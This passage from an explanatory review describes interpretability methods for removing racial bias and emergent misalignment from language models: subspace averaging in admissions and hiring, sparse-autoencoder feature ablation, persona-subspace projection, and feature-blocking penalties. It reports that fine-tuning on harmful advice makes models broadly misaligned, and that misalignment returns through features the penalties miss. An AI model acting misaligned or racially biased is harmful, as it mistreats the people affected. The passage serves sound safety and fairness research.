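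Nguyen and Tan then applied subspaces learned from admissions prompts to three new settings. Averaging worked well on hiring decisions, where it cut the bias score from 7.28 to 2.67 and barely changed the acceptance rate. When the admissions prompt presented the same facts as a bulleted list, the score fell from 9.50 to 3.11, but the admission rate also fell from 41% to 4%. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, averaging cut the score from 22.32 to 4.83. Averaging the model's entire activation at that layer did almost as well, so little of that reduction can be attributed to the race subspace. In Llama 3.2 3B, the other model, the edit helped with admissions but not with hiring, and it transferred even less.

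In these results, Gemma favoured opposite groups depending on whether race was stated or only suggested by names, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a single stored valuation. Without stated races, it admitted 62% of applicants with White names and 50% of those with Black names. With stated races, it admitted 19% of White applicants and 57% of Black ones. Perhaps safety training had taught it to react to explicit mentions of race, while names still evoked older associations. In that case, an edit that corrected the response to names could leave the response to stated race unchanged or even worsen it.

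Several differences might explain why Karvonen and Marks's edit carried over better. Their models were much larger, and they edited every layer and token instead of one layer at the last token. They computed their directions from averages over whole texts, whereas Nguyen and Tan trained their subspace on decisions in one format. That subspace may therefore encode both race and how Gemma uses it in that prompt. No experiment has shown which of these differences matter.

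### Removing a stereotype while keeping recognition

Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested both targets in the same model. They had Gemma 2 9B assign races and genders to first names, where there is a right answer, and to occupations, where there isn't. They split the model's activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network OpenAI used to find its toxic persona feature. They then switched off 100 features per layer and measured how the model's answers on both tasks changed. They measured bias by how far the model's assignments for occupations departed from an even split between groups.

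Switching off the features that contributed most to the model's answers about names gave the best result for race. This cut racial bias about occupations by 34.2%, while accuracy on names fell by only 2.1%. For gender, bias fell by 6.1% and accuracy rose slightly. So some of this model's stereotyping depends on features it doesn't need for recognition.

Strangely, though, features chosen for their contribution to recognizing names turned out to matter little for that task. Shan and Mueller report that many of them respond to formal or technical language instead of race. Another set of features raised racial bias by over 95%, and a third reduced accuracy on names by 14.5% with almost no benefit. Even the best set lowered bias for engineers and sheriffs but raised it for janitors and carpenters. A model that assigned races to occupations at random would also score as unbiased, so part of the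 improvement could be due to confusion.

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found a case where group information and stigma are harder to separate. They looked for the feature in Gemma 2 models that best predicted a patient's race from hospital notes. It responded to "African American", as expected, but also to cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration. Projecting out such a feature would remove some of both.

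Strengthening the feature also raised the share of patients classified as at risk of becoming belligerent, by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening features for White patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points. Ahsan and Wallace chose the strength partly by how often it made the model answer yes, which inflates the effect, but the contrast with the White features is still large.

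Removing the feature helped in a simple task. When the smaller model invented patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of them were Black. Removing the feature lowered this to 46%, while an instruction to avoid stereotypes lowered it to 64%. But on realistic tasks, such as judging a patient's risk from their notes or deciding on pain medication, removing a wider set of race features had almost no effect. An instruction to make no assumptions based on race reduced the bias in four of five tests, although it overcorrected in the cocaine test.

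This reverses the result for hiring, where instructions failed and the internal edit worked. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in complex medical tasks, race may be spread over many features and entangled with clinical concepts. They edited features mainly at one middle layer, and trying five layers did not help. Neither method is reliably better across tasks, so a developer would have to test both on their own task.

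### Removing a harmful character during training

An orientation towards a group might also be one trait of a harmful character, as the experiments on emergent misalignment suggest. In that case, the representation to change is that of the character. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, estimated such a representation in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. The model processed identical responses twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction describing the same speaker as carefully cautious, so the difference in activations came from the described speaker.

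Nadaf kept the four main directions of this difference in each of four unrelated domains, including code and sports, which gave one subspace per domain. These subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1, compared with less than 0.001 for random subspaces. This suggests that the model represented a reckless speaker in a similar way in all four domains. Most of the shared part lay outside a comparable subspace for writing style.

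Fine-tuning on harmful advice made 27.7% of the model's answers to a broad set of questions misaligned. When Nadaf projected the persona subspace out of the activations throughout fine-tuning, the rate was 0.0%. Projecting out a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. In a model without any harmful training, adding the persona subspace with increasing strength raised misalignment from 0% to 45.4%, while adding a random direction had no effect. These controls make general damage from editing activations an unlikely explanation for the result.

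The same projection did almost nothing when Nadaf applied it to the weight gradient, the list of weight changes that would lower the training loss. Misalignment was 26.6% with the projection and 26.7% without it. The projection kept weight changes from writing directly into the persona subspace, but changes in other directions probably altered what later layers received, and those layers could then produce the persona with weights they already had. The comparison isn't exact because the two experiments trained different sets of weights. Still, the result suggests that when a hostile direction is found in a model's activations, protecting the matching part of the weights may not keep the hostility out.

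Projecting the subspace out was less effective once a model was already misaligned, removing only 36% of the misalignment. Nadaf also tried to remove the persona from the weights after training, but when he added the persona direction back to the activations, misalignment appeared at the same dose as in the unedited model. These weaker results are more relevant to correcting a prejudice from a model's original training, because the prejudice has already formed by the time the developer finds it.

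Prevention also had a large drawback, because the projection blocked the behavior the model was trained to produce. The model gave the trained kind of bad advice in 90% of cases without the projection and in none with it. Nadaf measured this with the same alignment ratings as the main result, so the two results are not independent. The projection may have removed a tendency to harm people, or it may have left the model unable to portray a bad character at all, in which case it might be unable to write a convincing bigot for a novel. The study used only one model and did not test its general abilities with the projection in place.

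### Blocking features, and what happens with longer training

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used a gentler constraint. They compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after fine-tuning on bad financial advice and listed the features whose activity had changed most. They then tested whether each one could make the original model misaligned and make the misaligned model better. After ranking the features that passed, they kept 20 and added a penalty to later fine-tuning:

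loss = ordinary training loss + λ × sum of max(0, z − z₀)²

Here z is a feature's activity in the model during training, z₀ is its activity in the original model on the same text, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If z₀ is 2, the feature adds 9λ to the loss when z rises to 5 and nothing when z falls to 1. For features that become less active in misaligned models, the subtraction is reversed, so the feature adds to the loss only when z falls below z₀.

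Ordinary fine-tuning on financial advice made 40% of answers to unrelated questions misaligned. A λ of 1,000 lowered this to 21%, and a λ of 100,000 lowered it to 2.8% but made 12% of the answers incoherent. The features found with financial advice also worked for other kinds of training. Across six domains, including legal advice and insecure code, a λ of 13,000 cut misalignment by 93% on average, while incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points.

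Unlike the model in Nadaf's experiment, these models still showed the bad behaviour they had been trained on, only about 4% less often. So preventing a model from becoming harmful in general does not necessarily prevent it from learning the specific behaviour in its training data. If the training text consisted of hostile claims about the Velmari, a similar penalty might prevent the general harmfulness but leave those claims intact.

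The protection also wore off when Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued the fine-tuning for more passes through the data. Misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty. One possible explanation was that later layers might have learned to work around the penalty, which applied to layer 20, but misalignment came back even when those layers could not change. Replacing the activations at layer 20 with the original model's removed the misalignment again, so the cause was already present at that layer. A new search found other features there that could produce misalignment, and blocking these along with the original features kept it lower.

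The model had apparently learned the same behaviour through features that the penalty didn't cover. Nadaf reports that full projection still worked after a second pass through the data. That is encouraging, but the test was short. A letting agency that fine-tunes a model for a long time on biased decisions could rebuild a prejudice in much the same way. Anyone who blocks features linked to hostility should therefore keep training well after the block first seems to work, to check that it lasts.

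### Aiming at the valuation of a group

The experiments on hiring and admissions edited representations of who people are, and the last two changed the model's general character. None of them isolated a model's low opinion of one group. A researcher could try to isolate it by comparing the model's representations of contemptuous and respectful texts about the Velmari, then doing the same for another people with matching insults and compliments. If the first difference is (3, 4) and the second is (3, 0), then (3, 0) represents contempt in general and the remaining (0, 4) is specific to the Velmari.

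Even that remainder might only represent contempt that the model recognizes in a text. A fair-minded model needs to recognize insults, for example to moderate a forum. The researcher could check by running the model on rental applications that contain no opinions about anyone. If the activations move along (0, 4) whenever the applicant has a Velmari name, the contempt comes from the model. Setting the activation along that direction to its usual value for other applicants should then make the decisions fairer without affecting the model's ability to recognize Velmari names.
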